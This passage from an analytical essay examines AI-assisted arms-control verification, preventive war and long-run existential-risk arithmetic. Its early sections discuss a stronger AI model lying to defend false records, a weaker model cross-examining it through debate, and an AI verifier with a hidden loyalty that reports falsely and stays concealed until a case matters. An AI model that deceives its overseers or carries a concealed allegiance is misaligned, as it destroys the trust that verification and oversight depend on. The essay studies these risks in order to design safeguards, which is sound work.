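Shulman proposes that, until the technology matures, the weaker party use its own model to question the stronger party's, because checking an argument is often easier than coming up with one. The stronger model would have to follow strict rules, such as announcing what an experiment will test before running it, filming the experiment and giving consistent answers. The two states could test these rules in advance by training a model to lie while obeying them. If it could not deceive a weaker judge, the rules would be worth using.

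Suppose B has the stronger model and uses it to defend false records of its chip use. If A's model checks 200 entries, each with a 2 per cent chance of exposing the lie, A will catch B about 98 per cent of the time. If B's model cuts that chance to 0.1 per cent, A will catch B only 18 per cent of the time. The method therefore works best when the gap between the models is small, or when the records include measurements that B's model could not invent.

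Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested something similar. Two strong models read a story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. Weaker models that had not seen the story picked the right answer 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent without the debate. The weaker models did worse when they heard from only one strong model, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. A's position is closer to this second case. B could supply a second copy to argue against the first, but both might be loyal to B.

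Cross-examination also works much better for some questions than others. B's model can show A how each entry in a chip register matches a delivery and an electricity bill. But, as with sealed declarations, A would still have to find any data centre B left out. Shulman claims only that cross-examination could narrow the gap, perhaps on some critical questions.

### When two verifiers disagree

Suppose state A's verifier reports that state B is cheating, and B's verifier reports that B is not. Both verifiers have passed every test. Before the reports, A put the chance that B was cheating at 2 per cent. An honest verifier catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags a compliant state 5 per cent of the time, and the two verifiers' errors are independent. A verifier loyal to B would always report that B is not cheating.

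| What A believes about B's verifier | A's new estimate that B is cheating |
|---|---|
| It is honest | 4% |
| There is an even chance that it is loyal to B | 17% |
| It is certainly loyal to B | 27% |

If both verifiers were honest and both accused B, A's estimate would be 87 per cent. When they disagree, A's estimate depends heavily on how much it trusted B's verifier beforehand, so verification could remain politicised even if machines replaced human inspectors. If B is innocent, it will conclude that A's verifier is faulty or that A wants a pretext. A verifier's report against its own side would be much more persuasive, because a loyal verifier would never make one.

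The states could first run each verifier on the other's evidence. If the disagreement disappeared, differences in the data had caused it, and the states could investigate where those differences came from. If it remained, they could test both verifiers on old cases with known answers, though a hidden loyalty might not show until a case mattered. A third verifier could break the tie, but both states would then have a strong reason to corrupt it. The available evidence may not settle some disputes, as with the tremors of June 2020.

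The treaty would therefore need a rule for when the verifiers disagree. If B counted as innocent whenever they disagreed, it could cheat safely by corrupting its own verifier. But A could punish B whenever it liked if a single accusation triggered penalties. A better rule would require a physical inspection after any disagreement and treat refusal as a breach. B might still refuse, as Iran has, and say that it cannot safely admit inspectors while its rival is threatening to attack.

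## When one rival could win outright

Inspections and AI verifiers help keep the peace because a state that discovers a breach can respond to it. But a state that had already won by cheating would have little to fear from discovery. Whether an agreement can hold therefore depends partly on how likely cheating is to bring a lasting victory and how much that victory would be worth.

### What faster detection buys

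Suppose rival states A and B decide every year whether to keep an arms treaty. Each gets 3 in a year when both keep it and 1 in a year when both break it. A state that breaks it alone gets 5. Both keep the treaty until one discovers that the other has cheated, and then both break it for good.

If A cheats and B finds out within the year, A gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later year. Cheating does not pay as long as A values each year at least half as much as the one before, which means that its discount factor is at least 0.5. If A can hide its cheating for ten years, it gains 2 a year for a decade before the losses begin, and it keeps the treaty only if its discount factor is at least about 0.93. In general, if A can hide for *n* years, the treaty holds when

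*δ*<sup>*n*</sup> ≥ 0.5

A government can have a low discount factor because it might lose power, even if it cares fully about the future. If it saw a 10 per cent chance of losing power each year, its discount factor would be 0.9. It would cheat if it could hide the violation for ten years, but not if it could hide it for only six. Faster detection can therefore sustain a treaty between governments that do not expect to stay in power for long.

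### When cheating can bring permanent victory

Now suppose that after a year of cheating, A has a probability *p* of winning outright, which would be worth 10 a year from then on. If it fails, each state gets 1 a year forever. After A cheats, each later year is worth an average of 1 + 9*p* to it, compared with 3 under the treaty. Even if A is extremely patient, it keeps the treaty only if *p* is at most two ninths, or about 22 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is about 20 per cent.

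More patience cannot raise the limit further, because a patient state also gives more weight to the years after victory. Better detection still helps by lowering *p*, but only if B learns of the attempt in time to stop A from winning.

Drexler is much more hopeful about how rivals would weigh this choice. In *Coercive Cooperation* he gives these values, with A's first in each pair. He uses question marks because he thinks nobody can predict how a contest for domination would end.

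| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **A seeks domination** | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

Taken literally, these payoffs create a Prisoner's Dilemma, because A would get 100 by turning on a cooperative B and only 95 by cooperating. Drexler's argument works better if B would notice the attempt and fight back. A would then be trading a certain 95 for a gamble between 100 and −100, which is worthwhile only if its chance of winning is above 97.5 per cent.

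The two examples give such different answers because they put different values on peace, victory and failure. An attempt pays when the chance of success is above

(peace − failure) / (victory − failure)

| Case | Peace | Victory | Failure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The yearly treaty, for a very patient state | 3 | 10 | 1 | 22% |
| The same, but the winner has an even chance of losing control of its own AI and getting nothing | 3 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
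| The yearly treaty, but failure brings nuclear retaliation | 3 | 10 | −50 | 88% |
| Drexler's values | 95 | 100 | −100 | 97.5% |
| Drexler's values, but victory is worth 200 | 95 | 200 | −100 | 65% |

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much winning is worth. Drexler expects AI to make everyone so rich that conquest would add little. This is plausible for material welfare, but he concedes in a footnote that the 5-point gap may understate the value of "the joys of crushing an adversary" or regaining sacred national soil. A government might also value victory because it would never have to fear its rival again.

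The second row reflects an argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) that a state racing to build superintelligence might lose control of it, or that whoever ran the system might be able to rule at home without democratic checks. If leaders believed this, rivals would prefer shared restraint to a race, and each would race only if it expected the other to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a formal model to reach a similar conclusion, that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests. It judges that the scope for a moratorium is limited at present but may be growing.

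### Why fast shifts in power lead to war

B might not wait to see whether A tries to win. In the border province example, B attacked because A was about to become stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that the same reasoning explains several kinds of war, even when each side knows everything about the other.

Fearon argues that states can usually find a deal because peace preserves resources that war would destroy. But according to Powell, if power shifts far and fast enough, the rising state is certain to want to break its promises later. The declining state may then start a preventive war to avoid ending up in a weaker position.

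Powell finds the same mechanism in attacks by states that gain from striking first, since waiting gives that advantage to the other side. It can also explain wars over territory such as the Golan Heights, which strengthens whoever holds it in any later dispute. Since none of these wars requires secrecy or misjudgement, better information would not prevent them.

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, calculates how large the shift must be in a game with two rounds. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be A's chances of winning a war now and in the next round, and let *c* be B's cost of war as a share of one round's income from the territory. B attacks if

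*p*<sub>2</sub> > [(1 + *δ*)/*δ*]*p*<sub>1</sub> + [(1 − *δ*)/*δ*]*c*

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost of 0.1, B attacks if A's chance of winning is about to rise from 20 per cent to more than 43 per cent. The shift has to be this large because A can offer B all the income from the first round, which is half of everything at stake. In the border province example, the income continues forever, so one year's income is a much smaller share of what is at stake, and a rise from 50 to 80 per cent was enough.

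Better information can make war more likely. In Powell's reading, Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain about what Hitler wanted. A few days earlier, its foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

Powell also describes a cause of war that AI verification might do more to remove. A state may fight because deterring its rival forever would cost too much. If B has to spend 10 a year on its defences, the total cost in today's terms is 200 at a discount factor of 0.95. B may then prefer a war that would remove the threat for less. If reliable monitoring let B spend only 4 a year, the total would fall to 80.

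### Could AI give one state a decisive advantage?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes several writers who think AI could provide one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that if AI systems rapidly improved themselves, a lead of only months could be decisive, even against a rival with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a country with the only superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

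Unlike the Aztecs, who could not strike Spain itself, a nuclear power can destroy a stronger state's cities. To dominate such a rival, the leading state would have to destroy the rival's weapons before launch or intercept nearly all of them afterwards. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost, rather than physics, has prevented this so far. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can build more missiles than the defender can afford to stop.

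Pimpale expects AI to do so much engineering work by the mid-2030s that military hardware could cost a tenth as much to develop and make. The leading state could then afford radar satellites that spot submarines by their wakes, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Its rival could build more missiles, but each would cost more than the leader would spend to defeat it.

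Pimpale's figures are not enough to support this conclusion. In the example of AI reversing the balance, the cost of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only make an interceptor cost as much as a missile. The accounts of the two rocket companies in the article suggest a smaller saving. Research and administration make up between about half and 70 per cent of their spending, so eliminating both would cut costs by a factor of two or three. The rest of the hundredfold cut would have to come from manufacturing and materials. Pimpale expects larger savings in military work, where security and paperwork add a great deal to the price.

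Fearon, whose work on commitment problems Powell extended, doubts that AI will undo nuclear deterrence. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025), he argues that a disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right and that nobody could rehearse it against the real target. The defender could respond cheaply by adding decoys, choosing routes at random, disconnecting its launch systems from outside networks or keeping missile submarines in large lakes. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities.

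Suppose B has 100 launchers and A has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, A has only about a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. To reach the 97.5 per cent that Drexler's values require, A would need a 99.975 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. If the failures had common causes, A's chance of destroying them all would be higher, but a single fault could also leave B with dozens of launchers.

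Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani made a similar argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours. According to a summary, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, they think that even a 95 per cent effective strike would leave Russia or China able to do unacceptable damage. If Russia had 1,550 deployed warheads, the limit under New START, about 78 would survive such a strike. Patell and Guest report that Coates, in forthcoming work, also finds a decisive advantage unlikely, because the technical conditions for escaping retaliation are so demanding.

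The leader might also struggle to stay ahead. *Against racing to AGI* notes that on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies generally reach only level 2 or 3, while the best-resourced governments can defeat anything below level 5. A rival that kept stealing the leader's models, and had the skill and chips to use them, might never fall far behind.

Fearon doubts the value of trying to define superintelligence, since nobody can currently conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues, who are less reassured, replied in October 2026 that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They compare people speculating about the limits of superintelligence to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their argument is a good reason not to put the threat's probability at zero, but it doesn't support any particular higher number.

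The doubters have the better case about a deliberate strike on a large nuclear power in the near future. Their argument is weaker over centuries, because the defender has to counter every new threat in time. It also applies only to states with nuclear weapons. A treaty that abolished those weapons would remove the main reason for thinking that no state could win outright.

### Whether the weaker state would attack first

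A preventive war could start even if a decisive advantage were impossible. In his chapter in the same RAND collection, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, right or wrong. Katzke and Futerman use this point to argue against racing. If governments believe that superintelligence would be decisive, each has reason to attack a rival's project before it is finished. The project would be safe only if other governments did not understand the stakes, did not know about it, or thought they could finish first.

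A government might also hold back from a preventive attack for other reasons. Mueller suggests that China might let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then copy it and put it to use faster. An attack would interrupt the research China hoped to copy. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win a war between great powers quickly, and that preventive attacks should be unlikely if policymakers share this view.

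AI systems might encourage an attack if leaders asked them for advice. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises. In every game about a shift in power, their written reasoning favored acting before the balance changed. This was partly due to the instructions. One model wrote that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", so the experiment does not show that models would identify such an opportunity without being told about it.

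Better monitoring could help a worried state hold off from attacking. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that monitors a rival's nuclear programme but cannot see it clearly. The state attacks only when the bomb seems imminent, and sometimes attacks by mistake. Clearer monitoring should prevent some of these mistakes, but Bas and Coe find that it can also encourage states to start weapons programmes. One possible reason is that starting a programme is less risky if a rival can see that the bomb is still years away.

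### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

If A is about to gain a decisive advantage, it could try to dissuade B from attacking by showing that it would leave B alone. Patell and Guest study this problem from the point of view of the United States. In their model, A sends a signal, then B decides whether to attack. If B holds back, A gains the advantage and decides whether to use it.

Suppose each side loses 20 if they fight a war, and B loses 100 if A dominates it. A would gain 100 from dominating B if A is aggressive, and nothing if A is restrained.

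A might try to prove its good intentions by spending money it could never recover, a "sunk cost". A restrained A would pay up to 20, the amount it would save by avoiding war. An aggressive A would pay up to 120, because it would avoid war and also gain the chance to dominate. An aggressive A would therefore match anything a restrained A was willing to spend, so B could not use the spending to tell them apart. In Kydd's model, reassurance works only when peaceful states will take greater risks for cooperation than aggressive ones, but here the aggressive state has more to gain by seeming peaceful.

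A could instead "tie its hands" by making a promise that it would lose a lot by breaking, for instance by staking its reputation on it. With these figures, the loss would have to be at least 100 to stop an aggressive A. Patell and Guest call the difficulty of making the loss that large the power-shift problem. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and other countries could do little to punish a state that dominated them. As with assets in escrow, even a sum that looks enormous today might seem trivial after AI had made the United States far richer.

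The second difficulty is again the type-shift problem, since A's aims may change before it gains the advantage. If A will turn aggressive with probability *s*, and an aggressive government would break the promise, B expects to lose 100*s* by waiting and 20 by fighting, so it waits only if *s* is at most 20 per cent. If B would lose 80 by fighting, because A could retaliate with nuclear weapons, it would wait as long as *s* is at most 80 per cent.

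A could make abuse of its power harder by giving Congress more say over the use of force, but the effect would depend on which uses of force the law covered. Patell and Guest cite a 2014 bill that defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. A first strike by AI weapons might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours, and so fall outside that definition.

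A has less to prove when B is unsure whether A will gain a decisive advantage. If B is certain that A will gain one, A has to bring the chance that it would abuse that advantage down to 20 per cent. Suppose instead that B sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60 per cent chance that A would get it if it is. B then sees a 30 per cent chance that A will gain the advantage, so A only has to bring the chance of abuse down to about 67 per cent. B may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case A's promise would not have to last forever.

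Verification could remove this uncertainty, but confirming that A was pulling ahead would only give B a reason to attack, as in the example of the missile in the border province. B would also need proof that A could not use its capabilities against B.

### Sharing the lead

A could avoid the problem by not getting too far ahead. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that the size of the gap matters more than who builds superintelligence first, and that China is unlikely to be disempowered if its AI always stays nearly as good as America's. Mueller lists sharing technology as one way to make a rival prefer peace to an attack.

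Chadefaux gives this idea some theoretical support by proving that, in his model, shifts in power never cause war if states can bargain over power as well as territory. The rising state gives up enough of its future strength to make its promise believable, as the Soviet Union did when it removed its missiles from Cuba. AI seems well suited to such bargains because a trained model is easy to copy.

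Chadefaux's proof assumes that weapons add nothing to a state's income and that only two states are involved. Neither assumption fits AI very well. A would also give away much of its commercial advantage by sharing its best models. Third countries complicate such concessions too. France pulled its troops back 10 kilometres from the German border on 30 July 1914, but this did nothing to ease Germany's fear of Russia, and Germany declared war on France four days later.

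The leading state gains from sharing if it prevents an attack, although Pimpale thinks the leader has no incentive to sign a treaty from which only its rival would gain. With the figures above, A would lose 20 in a war. If A thought there was a 10 per cent chance that B would attack, it should be willing to give up as much as 2 to remove the danger. This incentive may be much smaller than the profits from staying ahead.

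A would also have to share its models quickly. If AI capabilities doubled every three months, a model that A shared six months after building it would be only a quarter as capable as A's latest. Sharing software alone would not be enough, because a state with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many copies of the same model.

Even perfect equality might not be safe. If two equal states each thought a secret sprint would give it a 50 per cent chance of permanent victory, both would cheat under the yearly treaty, because 50 per cent is well above the 22 per cent limit. Sharing would keep the peace only if each state could also detect a sprint and then catch up or defend itself before the other won.

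## What a small yearly risk adds up to over centuries

No treaty, defence or threat is likely to make war between great powers impossible, so even a long peace would carry some risk each year. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is 1 per cent each year. The chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 90 per cent for a century but only about 37 per cent for a thousand years.

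A hazard rate is the probability that something happens in a given year if it has not happened already. The table shows the chance of survival when the hazard rate stays constant.

| Hazard rate per year | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| One in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

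Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. According to *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. A nuclear war might leave enough people alive to rebuild, so the existential risk from war should be lower than the risk of war.

Lasting for the billions of years that Shulman had in mind would require an extremely low risk per century. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that even a one in 100 million chance of surviving another billion years requires a risk of no more than about two in a million per century. Shulman's figure of one in a million would be low enough, but many of the people most worried about existential risk put it at 15 to 20 per cent this century.

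One careless generation can also outweigh many careful ones. If it runs a one in ten risk, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average down to one in a million. Thorstad doubts they would cooperate, because each would bear only a tiny part of the harm of extinction and could do little to punish its successors. An AI institution that later governments could not change might solve this problem, but it would bind people who had no say in creating it.

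### When a treaty fails and states rebuild it

A treaty does not have to last forever to reduce the risk, because states can replace one that fails. Suppose A and B have a treaty that lasts 50 years on average, longer than any major arms control agreement that has ended. After each breakdown, they take 10 years on average to restore it. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year while the treaty is not in force and zero while it is.

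If *U* is the average time the treaty works, *D* the average time it is down and *h* the yearly risk while it is down, the long-run risk is roughly

*h* × *D*/(*U* + *D*) = 1% × 10/60 ≈ 0.17% a year

That comes to about 15 per cent a century, compared with 63 per cent with no treaty at all. (The formula slightly overstates the risk. If breakdowns and repairs happen at random, the exact figure is 0.16 per cent a year.) But the chance of surviving a thousand years would still be only about one in five.

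The treaty would have to last about 100,000 years on average to bring the risk down to 1 in 10,000 per century, Ord's estimate for all natural disasters combined. Faster repairs or less dangerous lapses would make that target much easier to reach.

| Time to restore the treaty | Yearly risk during a lapse | Risk per century if the treaty lasts 50 years | Average life needed for 1 in 10,000 per century |
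|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1% | 15% | 100,000 years |
| 1 year | 1% | 2% | 10,000 years |
| 10 years | 0.1% | 2% | 10,000 years |
| 1 year | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1,000 years |
| 1 month | 0.1% | 0.02% | About 80 years |

Restoring a treaty ten times faster reduces the risk about as much as making it last ten times longer, and it may be easier to do. For example, A and B could agree to keep their sensors running during a dispute. Strong defences like those Drexler proposes would make each lapse less dangerous. In the last row, the treaty has to last only slightly longer than the Antarctic Treaty has so far, but it also has to be restored in a month, and rivals rarely settle a serious quarrel that quickly.

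A lapse could also be more dangerous than never having had a treaty, because both states might rearm in a hurry. If treaties last 50 years and lapses last 10, the treaties still reduce the overall risk unless the rush to rearm makes each year of a lapse more than six times as dangerous as it would have been if there had never been a treaty.

The model assumes that the treaty works perfectly while it lasts. If hidden violations or faulty AI verifiers left a risk of 0.01 per cent a year while the treaty held, the total risk would be at least about 1 per cent a century, however quickly the states repaired each breakdown.

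A second treaty could provide a backup. If each of two treaties were not working a sixth of the time, and either alone could keep the peace, both would fail at the same time only one thirty-sixth of the time. The risk would then be less than 3 per cent a century. This assumes the treaties fail independently, but a single political crisis can easily damage several.

Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* models a similar future, in which dangerous and safe eras alternate. Adding a second dangerous era reduced the value of cutting risk by only about a fifth to a quarter. But a treaty that fails every few decades would keep creating new dangerous eras indefinitely.

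### How much a safer century is worth

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad builds on a model by Ord to calculate the value of making one century safer. Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*, and that each century carries the same extinction risk, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20 per cent a century, this is only four times the value of one century. Surviving the present century secures its own value, *v*, plus a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these come to *v*/*r*. If a treaty cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, it raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so its value is

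*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

A 10 per cent relative cut in risk is worth a tenth of a century's value whether the risk falls from 20 to 18 per cent or from 2 to 1.8 per cent. The first cut is more likely to save humanity, but humanity can then expect to die out sooner because the remaining risk is higher, and the two effects cancel out.

A permanent treaty that cut the risk in every century by a fraction *f* would add [*f*/(1 − *f*)] × *v*/*r* in value, where *v* is the value of one century and *r* is the risk per century without the treaty. If *r* is 20 per cent, halving the risk forever would add five centuries' worth of value, and cutting it by 90 per cent would add 45. These gains are large, but far smaller than the millions of years that optimists have in mind, because even a 90 per cent cut would leave a risk of 2 per cent a century.

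Thorstad's other model allows for a time of perils. The risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then falls to a lower level, *r*<sub>l</sub>, for good. A relative cut of *f* in this century's risk is now worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *fr*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup> × *v*(1 − *r*<sub>l</sub>)/*r*<sub>l</sub>

The first part is the extra value humanity can expect during the perilous centuries. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of the future from then on.

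If this century and the next each carry a 20 per cent risk, cutting this century's risk to 18 per cent raises the chance of surviving it by 2 percentage points. Humanity would still have only an 80 per cent chance of surviving the next century, so the chance of reaching safety rises by 1.6 points. If the later risk is 0.01 per cent a century, the safe future is worth about 10,000 centuries, and 1.6 per cent of that is 160 centuries. If the later risk is 15 per cent a century, as with the 50-year treaty, the whole gain is only 0.13 centuries.

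| Later risk per century | Value of the cut after 2 perilous centuries | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

Making the later period safe would be worth far more than the cut in risk itself. If the perilous period lasts two centuries, lowering the risk afterwards from 15 to 0.01 per cent per century raises the expected value of the future from about 5 centuries to about 6,400. But the lower risk would have to last for thousands of centuries, and Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today could have effects that far ahead.

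Short agreements can still be valuable if a safer period follows. Muñoz Morán gives an example in which the risk is about 20 per cent over the first century and 0.01 per cent a year for the next 9,900 years. In that example, halving the risk for the first five years is worth nearly 29 years of the present world.

A reduction in risk is worth more the longer it lasts, but with diminishing returns. In one of Muñoz Morán's scenarios with constant risk, extending a small reduction from 5 years to 50 raised its value more than ninefold, while extending it from 500 years to 2,000 raised it by less than half. Later years count for less because humanity is less likely to reach them. Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions reduce risk for more than 50 years.

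### Whether the hazard rate will fall

States might learn from each failure. Suppose the first treaty lasts 50 years and each new one lasts twice as long as the one before, with a ten-year lapse after each. Over 10,000 years there would be only 7 lapses, compared with about 167 if every treaty lasted 50 years. If the risk of catastrophe were 1 per cent a year during each lapse, the chance of surviving the whole period would be about 49 per cent instead of practically zero. If each lapse were also half as dangerous as the last, humanity would have about an 80 per cent chance of never suffering the catastrophe, even beyond those 10,000 years.

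There is some evidence that institutions learn from failure. The IAEA, for example, gained new powers after inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear programme. But institutions also have to keep up with new weapons, and experience with missiles may not help much with an unprecedented danger.

A model by Leopold Aschenbrenner also gives an economic reason to expect the risk to fall. In the model, people gain less from extra consumption as they grow richer and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so a society that allocates its resources well spends more of them on safety. The risk can then rise for a time before falling towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but objects that the greatest dangers come from new technology rather than consumption.

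Safety research can create dangers too. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it. Governments may also spend less on safety than the optimal amount in Aschenbrenner's model, since each country would prefer others to pay for protection that benefits everyone.

Thorstad doubts that political unity would reduce the risk enough either. India and China each contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so a world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either country, and might care less than seven times as much about preventing extinction. Thorstad allows for a factor of up to twenty, but considers even that far short of what the time of perils requires. This is a reasonable point about motivation, but it leaves out the main reason a singleton might help. If rivalry causes much of the danger, uniting the rivals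 would remove that danger even if nobody cared more about extinction.

### When nobody knows the hazard rate

Even if the yearly risk never falls, uncertainty about its size can make long survival much more likely than the average risk suggests. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI-enforced peace would cut the risk to one in a million a year, and a 90 per cent chance that the risk would stay at 1 per cent a year. Humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years would be 99 per cent in the first case and practically zero in the second, so the overall chance is about 10 per cent.

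The average of the two rates is 0.9 per cent a year, which would make survival practically impossible if it applied to all 10,000 years. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* warns against extrapolating a one-year forecast in this way. Each safe year is evidence that the true rate is low, and after 500 safe years the chance that the rate was one in a million would have risen from 10 to 94 per cent.

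Less extreme differences between risk estimates matter too. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and *Extinction risk and longtermism* reports that another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought this at least ten times too high. If the true yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.01 per cent, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18 per cent. Using the average of the two rates, 0.055 per cent, would give only 0.4 per cent.

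This calculation is correct, but it does not make the peace any safer. In the first example, there is still a 90 per cent chance that the world is on course for disaster. The calculation also depends on the 10 per cent figure, and much recent argument is about where such figures come from.

### The dispute over small probabilities

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. The published version more cautiously calls the arguments for it inconclusive. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replied that neither verdict would settle how valuable it is to reduce existential risk. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a safer century is worth 160 centuries, and a 99 per cent chance that it is worth 0.1 centuries, its expected value is about 1.7 centuries, nearly all of which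 comes from the unlikely case.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* similarly argues that very long futures would add little to the expected value only if their probability fell as fast as their value rose. By this reasoning, even a modest chance that the probability falls more slowly keeps the expected value enormous.

Thorstad answered in December 2025, in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He objected to giving a strong claim a 1 per cent chance without much evidence for it. To show how easy it is to invent such claims, he imagined a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would put its probability below 10<sup>−100</sup>.

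The time of perils hypothesis also combines the claims that risk is very high now, that it will fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and that it will then stay low for a million years or more. Thorstad does not think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1 per cent, or even near 10<sup>−15</sup>. He adds that defenders of the long-term view often use small probabilities to answer several objections at once, and that each use lowers the expected value.

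In a comment on the post, Yetter-Chappell replied that the 1 per cent was only an illustration, and that a time of carols is much less credible than a time of perils. This seems right, because people want to survive and will work to make the world safer, while nobody is working towards a time of carols. But Fearon's work on commitment problems shows that wanting peace isn't enough to get it, so this argument doesn't establish how large the probability should be.

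Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that published Muñoz Morán's work, lists 18 premises that the case for an AI-driven end to the time of perils might need. Some are moral, such as that future people matter about as much as present ones. If all 18 were necessary and independent, and each had a 75 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.56 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be 0.0004 per cent.

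Multiplying probabilities in this way can exaggerate the difficulty. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that some of the premises may be unnecessary and that many are correlated. For instance, an AI system able to prevent pandemics would probably also be better at stopping hostile AI. If the six premises behind a permanent peace were independent and each had a 75 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all six being true would be 18 per cent. The chance could be higher, however, because one premise being true could make others more likely.

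Even if humanity has a good chance of a very long future, a treaty signed today may not be the reason. If A and B would have made an equally good peace 30 years later, signing now removes 30 years of danger and changes little after that. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* argues that the effects of reducing near-term extinction risk probably fade quickly, and notes that one of Rethink Priorities' own models counts no benefits after the year 3023. Signing now could still matter enormously if it prevented a war in those 30 years that would have ended humanity.

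### Dangers that would remain in a peaceful world

Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. He gives misaligned AI about a 10 per cent chance of causing one, and engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers about 3 per cent each. A treaty that prevented war between states would not directly remove any of these risks, but it might reduce some of them, since rivals that felt safe would have less reason to rush AI development and could cooperate more easily against disease.

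Removing one danger is worth less when others remain. Suppose the total risk is 20 per cent a century, and war accounts for 5 percentage points of it. Ending war forever would lengthen humanity's expected future from 4 centuries to about 5.7. If war were the only danger, ending it would turn an expected future of 19 centuries into an unlimited one.

Thorstad found the same effect in a well-known estimate of the value of preventing biological catastrophes. In one version, each year of life saved cost between $18 and $50. After he included a total existential risk of 20 per cent a century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000.

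Rethink Priorities also mentions supervolcanoes, bursts of radiation from space, criminals or terrorists who gain control of obedient AI, and threats nobody has thought of. AI might help people survive some of these even if it could not prevent them. Settling other planets would protect against a local disaster such as an asteroid strike, but Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over Earth.

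The institution that keeps the peace could also become a danger. If it had a 1 per cent chance each century of turning into a tyranny that nobody could ever remove, the existential risk would be at least 100 times the target of 1 in 10,000 per century, even if the peace never failed.
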